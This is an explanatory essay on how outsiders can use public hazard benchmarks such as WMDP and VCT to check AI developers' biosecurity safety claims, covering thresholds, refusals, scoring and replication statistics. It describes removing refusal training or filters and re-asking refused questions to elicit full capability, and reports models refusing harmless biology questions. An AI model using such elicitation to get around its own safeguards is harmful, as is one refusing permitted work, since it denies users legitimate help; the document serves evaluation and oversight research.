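# Public hazard benchmarks as a check on AI developers' safety claims

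## What hazard benchmarks are and how developers use them

A hazard benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored automatically by software, that measures knowledge or skill useful for causing serious harm, usually in biology, chemistry or computer hacking. AI developers run these benchmarks on their models before release and use the scores to help decide whether to release a model and how strong its safeguards should be. They publish the scores in a system card (some developers call it a model card or model report), a document released with a new model that describes how they tested its safety. Some benchmarks are public question sets, so anyone, including academics, journalists and governments, can check a developer's safety claim by downloading the questions and answers, running them on the model and comparing the result with the published score.

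xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is a typical case. In August 2026 xAI, which also trades as SpaceXAI, reported that its new model scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses, and 90.0% on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public question set on hazardous knowledge. The company concluded that Grok 4.6 "scores below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge". FAIF is xAI's own safety policy, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, and dual-use knowledge is knowledge that serves legitimate research and weapon-making alike.

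An outsider has limited means of checking that conclusion. The biology section of the card gives no threshold values, so a reader has to look in the framework for a limit to compare with 67.4%. It also gives no human baseline (the score of people, usually experts, on the same questions), although expert virologists have averaged 22.1% on VCT, about a third of Grok's score. xAI also interprets the scores as a sign of limited uplift for people who already have training. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it, and none of the tests in that section measured this, because none involved people. An outsider can, however, get the WMDP questions, put them to Grok 4.6 and check whether 90.0% is about right.

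### Thresholds and rule-out claims

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. A developer makes a rule-out claim when it argues from test results that a model is below such a level, as xAI did for Grok 4.6.

Developers define their thresholds differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities and has determined that it does not cross CB-2. OpenAI calls its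 levels High and Critical, and it placed a biology model between them in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*.

Reflection AI released its first open-weight model in 2026. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the lowest risk rating, Limited, means that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar models already available. As competing models become more capable, a model can therefore be more capable and still be rated Limited. The Beam model scored 52% on the text-only part of VCT, where experts scored 21.1%, but was rated Limited for biological weapons, largely because competing models were about as good.

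Anthropic's and Reflection AI's definitions describe what people could do with the model's help, or how the world would change, but don't include a test score. Someone at the company has to judge what a score of 52% or 90% means in those terms, and most disputes over rule-out claims are about this judgment.

A developer can also avoid the step. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says a developer can argue that a system is safe either because it lacks dangerous capabilities or because it would be safe even if it had them. During 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI switched to the second argument for biology, saying that their most powerful models might be dangerous but that their protections would hold. Developers continued to claim that models lacked dangerous capabilities at the higher levels, such as CB-2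 and Critical. xAI's conclusion about Grok 4.6 looks like a partial return to the first argument, though the company also describes filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons.

Whether a developer can rely on safeguards depends on how it releases the model. Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 are closed models, so outsiders can use them only through services that their developers control, and the developers can add filters to those services. Beam is an open-weight model. Anyone can download its trained parameters, run them on their own machines and alter them, including by training the model not to refuse requests. A rule-out claim therefore matters more for an open-weight model, and it is also easier to check because outsiders have the whole model.

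Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, settings and extra training that a tester uses to get a model's best performance. A refusal to answer lowers the score without showing that the model lacks the ability. Developers therefore often test a version without refusal training or filters. Anthropic calls its version "helpful-only", and xAI ran its biology benchmarks without the protections that ordinary users meet. An outsider with an ordinary account may get a lower score just because of those protections. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), which compared several developers' reports, found that all of them were weak at listing elicitation conditions and at giving examples of the test material.

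### WMDP, a public question set

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released WMDP in March 2024 together with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of academics and technical consultants. A few months earlier, a White House executive order had drawn attention to the risk that AI models would help people make biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and developers and governments had started to write tests for that risk. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that those tests were private, so researchers outside the companies could not use them to measure the risk or try to reduce it. It also argues that the tests were narrow, because each covered a few specific routes to harm, and a model that could not help with those might still help with others.

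The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. It cost more than $200,000 to develop, or roughly $55 a question. Domain experts began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker has to get through. The chemistry stages run from buying the ingredients through synthesis and purification to transport and use. The hacking stages run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. The hacking model emphasises finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them, because that is often the hardest part. The experts then wrote questions that an attacker might face during these stages, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

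A freely downloadable set of truly dangerous questions and answers would help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore asked about knowledge that comes before hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a component of it, assuming that a model that knows one will tend to know the other. This is why the benchmark's name includes "proxy". They dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question solely for sensitive content, and took legal advice on American export controls. In biology, they also chose not to add material on how a pandemic agent might be released. As a result, the benchmark deliberately has the least coverage of the most dangerous knowledge.

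The format is that of a school exam. An invented and harmless question in the same style would look like this:

> A baker leaves bread dough overnight at 4 °C instead of at room temperature. What happens to the rise?
>
> A. It slows down, because yeast ferments more slowly in the cold.
> B. It speeds up, because cold air holds more oxygen.
> C. It stops for good, because yeast dies at 4 °C.
> D. It stays the same, because temperature does not affect yeast.

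The testing software gives the model the question and the four options, takes the letter from A to D that the model rates most probable, and counts it as right if it matches the key. The score is the share of right answers, so blind guessing gives 25%. In the original tests, Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 63.7% on the biology questions and 44.0% on the cybersecurity questions. Grok 4.6 scores 90.0% and 90.1%.

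The number of questions in the WMDP benchmark has changed, which matters when comparing scores over time. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's web announcement, gives the total as 4,157, while the later version of the paper gives 3,668. The announcement also describes the benchmark's other purpose, testing methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a model.

### What a low score and a high score support

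According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack. A high score does not necessarily mean that a model is unsafe, because the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

Multiple-choice hazard benchmarks test knowledge that is necessary for giving serious help but far from sufficient. A model that cannot pick the right answer out of four is unlikely to be able to guide someone through the whole process, so a low score can support a claim that the model lacks this ability. A high score cannot by itself establish that a model is dangerous, since many students could pass the same exam without knowing how to build anything.

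Even a low score is evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge only if two conditions hold. First, the public questions must be a good proxy for the knowledge that matters. There is some evidence that they are. The Center for AI Safety kept the most hazardous questions out of the public set, and found that when researchers removed the public knowledge from a model, it also lost the knowledge behind the withheld questions. But that model was altered on purpose, and one that is merely weak on the public questions could have different gaps. Second, the model must have answered as well as it could. A low score is not evidence of ignorance if the model refused half the questions or the tester was careless.

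The rule also gives no number for "low". Reflection AI describes Beam's 62.4% on the chemistry questions as a sign of limited capability. That score is well above the 25% expected from guessing and well below the 78.2% of the best model in the same comparison, so a sceptic could fairly call it a pass or a fail.

Under the rule, Grok 4.6's score of 90.0% on the biology questions cannot support a rule-out claim, and neither can its VCT score, which is three times that of the experts. Neither result shows that Grok 4.6 is dangerous, but the claim that it is "below the thresholds" needs other support, much of which presumably comes from where xAI set the thresholds.

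### Four degrees of openness

Benchmarks vary widely in how much of them outsiders can see, which determines what outsiders can check. They can be sorted into four levels of access: downloadable, described but shared only on request, named but not described, and unreported.

Anyone can download WMDP's questions and answer key without asking permission, and Reflection AI used a fixed snapshot of the public test set in 2026. Access to the accompanying collection of biology papers, which researchers use when they try to remove knowledge from models, is more restricted. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped build WMDP, holds the collection and has shared it through a request form that requires applicants to name their institutions and collaborators and agree not to pass the papers on without permission.

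VCT is the main example of a benchmark that its makers describe publicly but share only by arrangement. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced it in 2025. It tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment, or what to do next, often from an image. SecureBio chose methods with dual-use potential and left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. The original version has 322 questions. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-fields. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions matched to their specialties.

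The 22.1% should also be compared with a lower guessing rate than WMDP's 25%. In the recommended format, each VCT question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if the model picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. Random guessing would be right once in 16 tries on a question with four statements, and about once in a thousand on a question with ten.

Anyone can read how VCT works, but testers get the questions from its makers or through intermediaries. Anthropic wrote in an earlier system card, quoted on TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page, that VCT is "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body. Reflection AI had a July 2026 version with 279 questions, 172 of which need images. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and got 52.0%, the highest VCT score of any model it had tested.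 xAI's figure for Grok 4.6 is more than 15 points higher. Grok may be that much better at virology, or xAI may have used a different version or answer format. Readers can't tell which from xAI's card, and they can't check for themselves without the questions.

Developers disclose little about some benchmarks beyond their names. xAI's card lists two internal ones, "Biosecurity VCT" and "BioUseBench", with a sentence or two of description each. Both are private tests, so only the body that runs them and those it chooses can see the questions. Biosecurity VCT is easily confused with VCT, and xAI cites the VCT paper beside both. But Biosecurity VCT combines questions the model should answer with questions it should refuse, so its score of 47.8% doesn't measure virology skill the way the 67.4% on VCT does.

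| Test in the Grok 4.6 card | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Who can get the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 90.9% | 90.0% | Anyone |
| WMDP, chemistry | 87.3% | 85.3% | Anyone |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 83.2% | 90.1% | Anyone |
| VCT | 65.5% | 67.4% | Testers who obtain them by arrangement |
| Biosecurity VCT | 44.1% | 47.8% | xAI |
| BioUseBench (share of severe requests refused) | 83.3% | 90.7% | xAI |

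The last degree is a test with no published result. When xAI launched its earlier model Grok 4 in July 2025, it published no system card. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, advises xAI and is an author of WMDP, told critics that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no details of the results (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders could not check his claim. xAI later filled the gap with its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August. A test can also be available to some developers but not to the public. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists three further biology benchmarks as non-public, but Reflection AI ran all three on Beam.

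### What openness is for, and the case for secrecy

The simplest use of a public question set is to reproduce a developer's reported score. Reflection AI reported that Beam scored 62.4% on the 408 chemistry questions of WMDP, and it specified the testing software, prompt format and scoring rule. Anyone with enough computing power to run Beam can repeat the test. If they got 75%, Reflection AI would need to explain the difference.

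Developers also use hazard benchmarks to compare models, perhaps the more valuable use in practice because a score means little on its own. In the card, xAI compared Grok 4.6 with rival models on most coding tests but only with its own predecessor in the biology section. A reader with the WMDP questions can test the rival models on them, but nobody outside xAI can do that with BioUseBench.

Outsiders can also use public benchmarks to contest a developer's conclusion, even where the reported score is right. Because they can read the questions, they can argue that the questions are too easy or measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI, a research institute, makes this kind of argument in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. It found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests in the field were saturated, meaning that models scored so high that the tests no longer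 separated them. VCT was the exception among the main tests that developers used at the time. Outsiders can also contest a claim without seeing the questions, as the group MCNAIR did in its *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* card, but then they have only what the developer, in this case Anthropic, chose to publish.

Developers have serious reasons to keep hazard tests private. Published questions can end up in the data used to train the next model, which may then score well from memory alone, a problem called contamination. Reflection AI counts it as a merit of the 50 hacking challenges it got from the security company Irregular that nobody has published them, so Beam cannot have learned the solutions beforehand. Private tests can also ask about the dangerous knowledge itself, which WMDP had to avoid, without the risk that publication would help an attacker. And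 a threshold like CB-2 concerns long pieces of expert work that a downloadable exam can hardly imitate. A developer who keeps its tests private for these reasons can still offer outsiders evidence such as an attestation, a signed statement by an independent body that it has seen the withheld evidence and what it found there. The reader then has to trust that body and the developer's choice of it.

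## Re-running a developer's published score

The software for re-running a WMDP score is free. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, maintains an open-source collection of tests called Inspect Evals. According to Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a tester installs two packages, then runs one command each for the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions, naming the model in each command. The output is the percentage of correct answers.

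Nobody seems to have published a full replication of a developer's hazard score, in which an outsider matched the developer's set-up point by point and reported a second score. Outside scores of any kind are scarce. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covered 40 technical reports on open-weight models, of which eight included any third-party evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

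When an outsider's score differs from the developer's, the most likely explanation is some difference in how the two ran the test, and most of the work of replication is finding it. The mismatch does not by itself show that the developer misreported its score.

### Matching the set-up

An outsider re-running a developer's published score has to match the questions, model version, prompt, tools, treatment of refusals, scoring method and number of runs. If the system card omits any of these, the outsider has to guess, and a wrong guess can move the score by several points.

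Tests run under the same benchmark name can use different questions. ProtocolQA is a public test from the research organisation FutureHouse that asks a model to find what is wrong with a laboratory procedure. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon gave Nova 2.0 Lite 108 ProtocolQA questions. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that Meta gave its coding model, Code World Model, 82. The text-only part of VCT had 101 questions when Meta used it and 107 in the release that Reflection AI used. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compares official results from HELM, a public suite of language-model tests, with local re-runs. On one test, the two used the same recipe but drew different questions from the same source. A developer can prevent this by stating how many questions it used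 and which release they came from. Otherwise, an outsider may re-run the test on different questions and have no way of knowing.

The model's name is also unreliable. Reuel and colleagues, for example, found one model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and had to build a system to match such labels before they could compare any scores. Versions of a model also differ. SecureBio's 52.0% on VCT came from the later of two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off. The version on sale may have had further training, and an outsider will be testing it with the filters on. Open-weight models are easier to match because the outsider can download the same file, but Reflection AI also prepared Beam to run in compressed formats, and a compressed copy can answer some questions differently. If the system card doesn't identify the version,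 the developer can blame any disagreement on the outsider testing the wrong one.

The prompt, settings and tools also affect the score, and Meta lists them for each of the four models it compared. It followed each developer's recommendation for temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words, using 0 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.7 for Qwen3-Coder and 1.0 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and its own model. Meta found that its own model did best on written biology and chemistry questions without a system prompt, the standing instructions that go before a question, so it omitted the system prompt for those tests. Tools can matter far more than the prompt or settings. On LitQA, a set of questions whose answers usually lie in one particular scientific paper, all four models did much better when they could search a collection of papers.

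Developers often try several set-ups and report the best result. This is reasonable in a hazard test, which aims to find the most a model can do, but readers need to know about it. Amazon reports the best result for Nova 2.0 Lite across three reasoning modes, which vary how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Even if the three modes were equally good, an outsider who re-ran the test in one of them should expect a slightly lower score, because the best of three results tends to be higher than the result of a single fresh run.

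Few testers publish these details. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, the prompt template or the maximum answer length. Where a developer and a third party had both reported on the same thing, the third parties gave these settings 16.6% of the time and the developers 0.0% of the time.

Developers need to state how they score refusals, because the same answers can yield two scores. Reflection AI gave Beam a biology test called World-Class Biology, which requires written answers on rare expert knowledge, and Beam refused 4.9% of the time. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scored 37.9% and came eighth of 13 models. If they are excluded, it scored 39.8% and came sixth. On VCT, Reflection AI didn't identify refusals and marked any answer that didn't match the key as wrong. The rule usually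 matters less on WMDP. Meta found, for example, that gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions, or about eight. An outsider who gets far more refusals than the developer did probably has a different version of the model, which is a problem of access.

### How an answer becomes a score

A multiple-choice test can be scored in at least two ways, and they can give different results. The original WMDP tests counted the letter that the model rated most probable as its answer. Under this method, a model can't refuse, ramble or reply in the wrong format, but it also can't reason before answering. The method only works if the tester can see the probabilities, which the services for closed models do not always show. The Inspect Evals code instead prompts the model to reply with only the word ANSWER, a colon and a letter, and then reads the letter from the reply.

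Software that reads a model's written reply can miss a correct answer. Reflection AI ran into this problem on VCT and two other SecureBio tests. The prompt in Inspect AI, the software on which Inspect Evals runs, told models to reply in the form "ANSWER: $LETTERS", where "$LETTERS" was a placeholder for their choices. Some models copied the dollar sign into their replies, and the software then treated their answers as missing. Reflection AI fixed this by deleting the dollar sign from every model's replies before reading them. It still required each choice to match the key exactly.

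A model that knows 85% of the answers on a 1,273-question test and copies the dollar sign in one reply out of 30 would lose about 36 right answers, or nearly three points. This error is dangerous because it makes the model look less capable than it is and a rule-out claim look better supported. The WMDP prompt in Inspect Evals has a similar placeholder ("$LETTER"), so anyone who uses it on a new model should read a sample of the raw replies before trusting the score.

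Llama 4 Maverick and Meta's own model sometimes gave badly formatted answers to multiple-choice questions, so Meta used another language model to work out which option each answer referred to. An outsider who ran Meta's questions with a simpler program could get a lower score just because the program failed to recognize some of those answers.

Sometimes the published score is the faulty one. *Every Eval Ever* describes a reasoning test on which the official HELM records for the Pythia models contained only empty replies, each scored zero. The local re-runs produced text and scored low, but above zero. Comparing individual replies revealed the fault, which would not have been noticed from the totals because a weak model might well score zero.

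### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

Outsiders can't reproduce a developer's test setup without knowing its details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose when they report chemical or biological benchmark results, with 28 criteria in six groups. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The researchers, from groups including GovAI, METR and SecureBio, took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

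| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test bears on, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, where the answer key came from, and who or what did the grading |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts and tools |
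| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, the uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test and how the testers recruited them, or why there is no human baseline |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have overturned it, expected progress, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

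A grader gives a report one point for each criterion it fully satisfies, half a point for each where it meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives, with one set for human graders and another for automatic ones, so no single test has to meet all 28. The information has to be in the developer's own report, so a system card gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Developers may hold back sensitive details if they provide an attestation.

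STREAM's groups of criteria on test construction, elicitation and performance cover nearly everything a replication needs. The other three groups matter more to someone who accepts the score but doubts the conclusion. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get high marks for fully describing a bad test. Replication may be impossible even when a report gets full marks. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the developer may have used a private model version, private software or private questions.

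Developers often leave basic details of their methods out of model reports, and sometimes alter a published benchmark without clearly explaining the change, according to a paper on why the field needed a standard. The paper bases its claim about omissions on earlier reviews, not its own count. Its example of an altered benchmark is ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test. OpenAI removed the options and had its o3 model write its own answers, to make the test "harder and more realistic". That probably made it a better test of whether a model could help someone in a laboratory. But an outsider who ran the public multiple-choice version on o3 would get a score that couldn't be compared with OpenAI's, and human scores from the multiple-choice version wouldn't apply to OpenAI's version without further work.

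The example is a little unfair to OpenAI. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, published two months later by three people who had all worked on STREAM, credits the company with explaining this change very clearly. It also seems to be the only published grading with the standard. It covers OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025.

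None of the developers did well. OpenAI's account of its ProtocolQA test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and its account of another biology test met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best result for any one test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The developers might have done much better by copying one another's reporting. Counting the best treatment of each criterion across the three reports, 16 of 23 were at least partly met, eight of them fully, and no company met the other seven. The reports lacked sample questions and elicitation details, and none stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion.

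The graders had helped write the standard, but for most tests two of them worked separately and then settled their differences with the third. They also sent the results to the companies for objections. The reports they picked were among the most detailed of the time, so the rest of the industry would probably have scored lower.

No grading of a 2026 report appears to be public, and practice may have improved in places since the earlier reports that were graded. In the Beam report, Reflection AI gives most of what a replicator would ask for about each SecureBio knowledge test it ran: the number of questions, the release date, the scoring rule, the number of runs and a human reference score. Governments have begun to request such details too. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) tells evaluators to document their methods, specify the configuration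 they tested and report uncertainty.

### Is a three-point gap real?

Suppose a developer reports 85% on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, and an outsider who has matched the set-up as closely as possible gets 82%. The developer's run contained 1,082 right answers and the outsider's 1,044, a difference of 38. The outsider has to decide whether that difference is due to more than chance.

The usual calculation treats the two runs as independent samples, as though each tester had drawn a separate set of 1,273 questions from an enormous pool. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, for the gap is then

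√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,273 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 1,273) ≈ 0.0147

or about 1.5 percentage points. The gap is 3.0 points, so it is about two standard errors wide. Luck alone would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in 25. A developer could reasonably call it noise.

But the testers didn't draw separate questions. They used the same ones, and a question that is hard for the model in one run is usually hard for it in the other. The independent-samples calculation allows for the chance that one tester drew an easier set, which can't have happened here. It is better to line the runs up question by question. Suppose the comparison looks like this:

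| | Outsider's run right | Outsider's run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's run right** | 1,022 | 60 |
| **Developer's run wrong** | 22 | 169 |

The runs agree on 1,191 questions, and those questions can't show which run did better. That leaves the 82 on which they disagree. If the two set-ups were equivalent, each of these would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like the toss of a coin, and the split should be close to 41 and 41. The actual split is 60 and 22. The standard test for this situation, McNemar's test, divides the difference by the square root of the total:

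(60 − 22) / √(60 + 22) ≈ 4.2

A result of 4.2 standard errors would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand times. The gap is still 38 questions, but the evidence that something differs between the runs is now about twice as strong, because the paired test removes the chance variation in which questions were selected, which both runs shared.

The disagreements in this example need explaining because they fall so heavily on one side, not because of their number. The runs agree on 94% of items. In the HELM comparison, *Every Eval Ever* found that official and local scores matched on about 92% of the items in a test of factual knowledge, as one would expect from models that choose their words partly at random.

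An outsider can make a paired comparison only with the model's answer to every question from the developer's run, and developers normally publish just the total. From the totals alone, the two runs could disagree on anywhere from 38 to 420 questions, and the paired result could be anywhere from 1.9 to 6.2 standard errors. A file listing the model's answer letter for each question would let an outsider calculate the result. For a public set like WMDP, releasing that file seems unlikely to do harm, since the questions and the key are already online.

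The paired test allows for luck on each question separately, but not for anything that shifts a whole run at once. A server might have cut long replies short during one run, or the developer might have updated the model without announcing it or published the best of five attempts. With only one run on each side, any of these would look the same as a lasting difference between the set-ups.

Scores can vary a great deal between runs of the same test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one unchanged configuration on LiveMCPBench, which tests how well a model uses software tools across 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If chance had affected each task independently, the standard deviation could have been at most about 4.7 points, so something may have raised or lowered scores across whole runs, though 23 runs are too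 few to be sure. Part of the variation came from the grader, a language model that wrote new marking criteria for every run. WMDP has a fixed answer key, so its scores should vary much less, but a tester can't know how much less without running it more than once.

So the outsider in the example should repeat the test, perhaps five times. If all five scores fall between 81.5% and 82.5%, a bad run by the outsider doesn't explain the gap, and the next step is to change one setting at a time until the score moves towards 85%. If they range from 80% to 86%, the outsider has no reason to dispute the published score. The developer should also have repeated the test before publishing. Reflection AI ran each automated biology benchmark three times and pooled the attempts, and SecureBio ran VCT at least ten times on GPT-5.5.

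Published error margins don't always help, because testers use them to mean different things. SecureBio's 52.0% has a margin of ±0.3 points, which presumably reflects only the variation between runs. Drawing 322 questions at random would by itself give a standard error of nearly three points. Meta's score for gpt-oss-120b on the WMDP biology questions is 86.3% ± 1.9, and Meta explains that its margins combine the limited number of questions with the variation in a model's answers. Almost all of the 1.9 comes from the number of questions. That margin suits a claim about hazardous biology in general, but someone who repeats the test on the same 1,273 questions needs a narrower one that covers only the variation between runs. A repeat score of 84.8% would fall inside Meta's margin and could still reflect a real difference between the set-ups.

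### One model, two testers

There seems to be no published case where a developer and an outsider both scored the same model on WMDP and both set-ups were described. The closest case is two models that OpenAI and SecureBio both tested on VCT, whose questions are available only by arrangement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* sets the results side by side.

| Model | Tester | Score | Questions | What counted as right |
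|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | 59% | Early version of VCT | Choosing the single right option |
| o1 | SecureBio | 35% | Final version | Choosing every right statement and no wrong one |
| o3 | OpenAI | 59% | Early version of VCT | Choosing the single right option |
| o3 | SecureBio | 44% | Final version | Choosing every right statement and no wrong one |

Neither tester made a mistake. OpenAI disclosed that it used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out. The question sets also differed slightly, and the elicitation may have differed too, so the table can't show how much of each gap is due to the format. The format is still the most likely cause, because finding every right statement is much harder than finding one.

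The choice of format also changed the conclusion. On OpenAI's figures, o3 was no better at virology troubleshooting than the older o1, but on SecureBio's it was nine points better, probably because OpenAI's easier format no longer distinguished between strong models. A reader with only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 brought no new ability in one of the areas that biosecurity experts worry about most.

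That reader also could not have corrected for the format afterwards. The gap between the two testers' scores is 24 points for o1 and 15 for o3, so no fixed adjustment converts a score from one format to the other. If xAI used the easier format for Grok 4.6, nobody can convert its VCT score to compare it with SecureBio's score for GPT-5.5.

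## Getting access to a model that can be tested

A public question set doesn't give outsiders access to the model in the state the developer tested, so they may test the wrong model even if they match the questions, prompt and scoring rule.

Access is easiest for open-weight models, because an outsider can keep a copy of the weights for years and train the model to stop refusing. That training is sometimes necessary, since open-weight models refuse requests too. Reflection AI tested 13 models on the dangerous requests in BioTIER, a SecureBio benchmark that measures which biology requests a model declines. Beam declined 64.6% of these requests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3% and Meta's Muse Glimmer 77.1%.

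A closed model has two layers of protection. The developer trains the model to decline some requests and also runs filters that can stop a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Outsiders see only the end result, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is hard to work out which layer stopped an answer.

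Only the developer and its chosen partners can query a closed model with its safeguards turned off, and the scores in system cards often come from that version.

### What refusals do to a score

Suppose an outsider asks a closed model 1,000 questions. The model refuses 400 and answers 600, 540 of them correctly. Its score is 54% (540 out of 1,000) if the outsider counts refusals as wrong answers, and 90% (540 out of 600) if the outsider excludes them.

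Neither figure measures the model's ability on the whole set, because nobody has seen its answers to the other 400 questions. Its true score could be anywhere from 54%, if it would have got them all wrong, to 94%, if it would have got them all right. Guessing at random among four options on those questions would bring its score to about 64%. The 90% figure is right only if the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the rest, and there is little reason to expect that. Filters and refusal training target particular subjects, which may be the ones the model knows best or worst.

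The two figures can test different claims. The 54% shows what an ordinary user gets, so it bears on a claim that the released product gives the public little help. The model's ability is also at least that high, so the score would be good evidence against a claim that the model was below a 50% threshold, despite the 400 refusals. But it can't support a rule-out claim while the other 400 answers are unknown. The 90% covers only the 600 questions that the model answered. An outsider can use it to check the developer's score on those questions, but only if the developer has published its answers question by question.

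The outsider can conclude only that the developer's score on the whole set should be between 54% and 94%. A reported score of 50% or 97% would need explaining, but any score within the range is consistent with what the outsider saw. The width of the range always equals the refusal rate, so an outsider who wants to detect a three-point error needs a model that refuses fewer than about 3% of the questions.

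Testers can sometimes run WMDP without refusals distorting the score. In Meta's test, gpt-oss-120b refused almost nothing. BioTIER includes direct requests for the kind of dangerous material that WMDP leaves out, and the same model refused about half of them. Refusals therefore probably distort scores most on the tests that come closest to the real hazard.

Cautious models also refuse harmless questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 requests that a model should refuse if they come from the general public and 144 that it should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the first group, the most of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the second. The harmless questions it refused were mostly about subjects close to dangerous ones. WMDP's questions are about such subjects too.

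Testers count refusals differently. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology research prompts, records a block by the provider's filter as a refusal. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, reports provider blocks and the model's own refusals separately and leaves both out of its pass rate. Marshall and colleagues first look for a signal from the provider that a filter acted, then have three language models vote on whether each remaining reply contains what the user asked for. They found that gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1% of the dangerous requests, while Reflection AI reported 61.3% for the same model. The model's weights are public and fixed, so the 14-point gap must come from something else, such as the settings, the graders, the version of the prompts or the service that hosted the model.

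An outsider can narrow the range of possible scores by repeating the questions that a model refused. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that refusals were inconsistent between runs, so a model may answer a question on the third attempt after refusing it on the first. But repeated requests for hazardous information may look like misuse to the company that runs the service.

### Models that change under the same name

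A developer can change a closed model or its filters without changing the model's name. Marshall and colleagues ran BioTIER on four leading closed models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous requests refused, May | Dangerous requests refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
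| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Google's service-level filter seems to account for the change in Gemini. In May none of the model's refusals came from the filter, and in July almost all of them did. The share of harmless questions that the four models answered changed by no more than about two percentage points, so an outsider who tested them only with harmless biology questions would have noticed almost no change.

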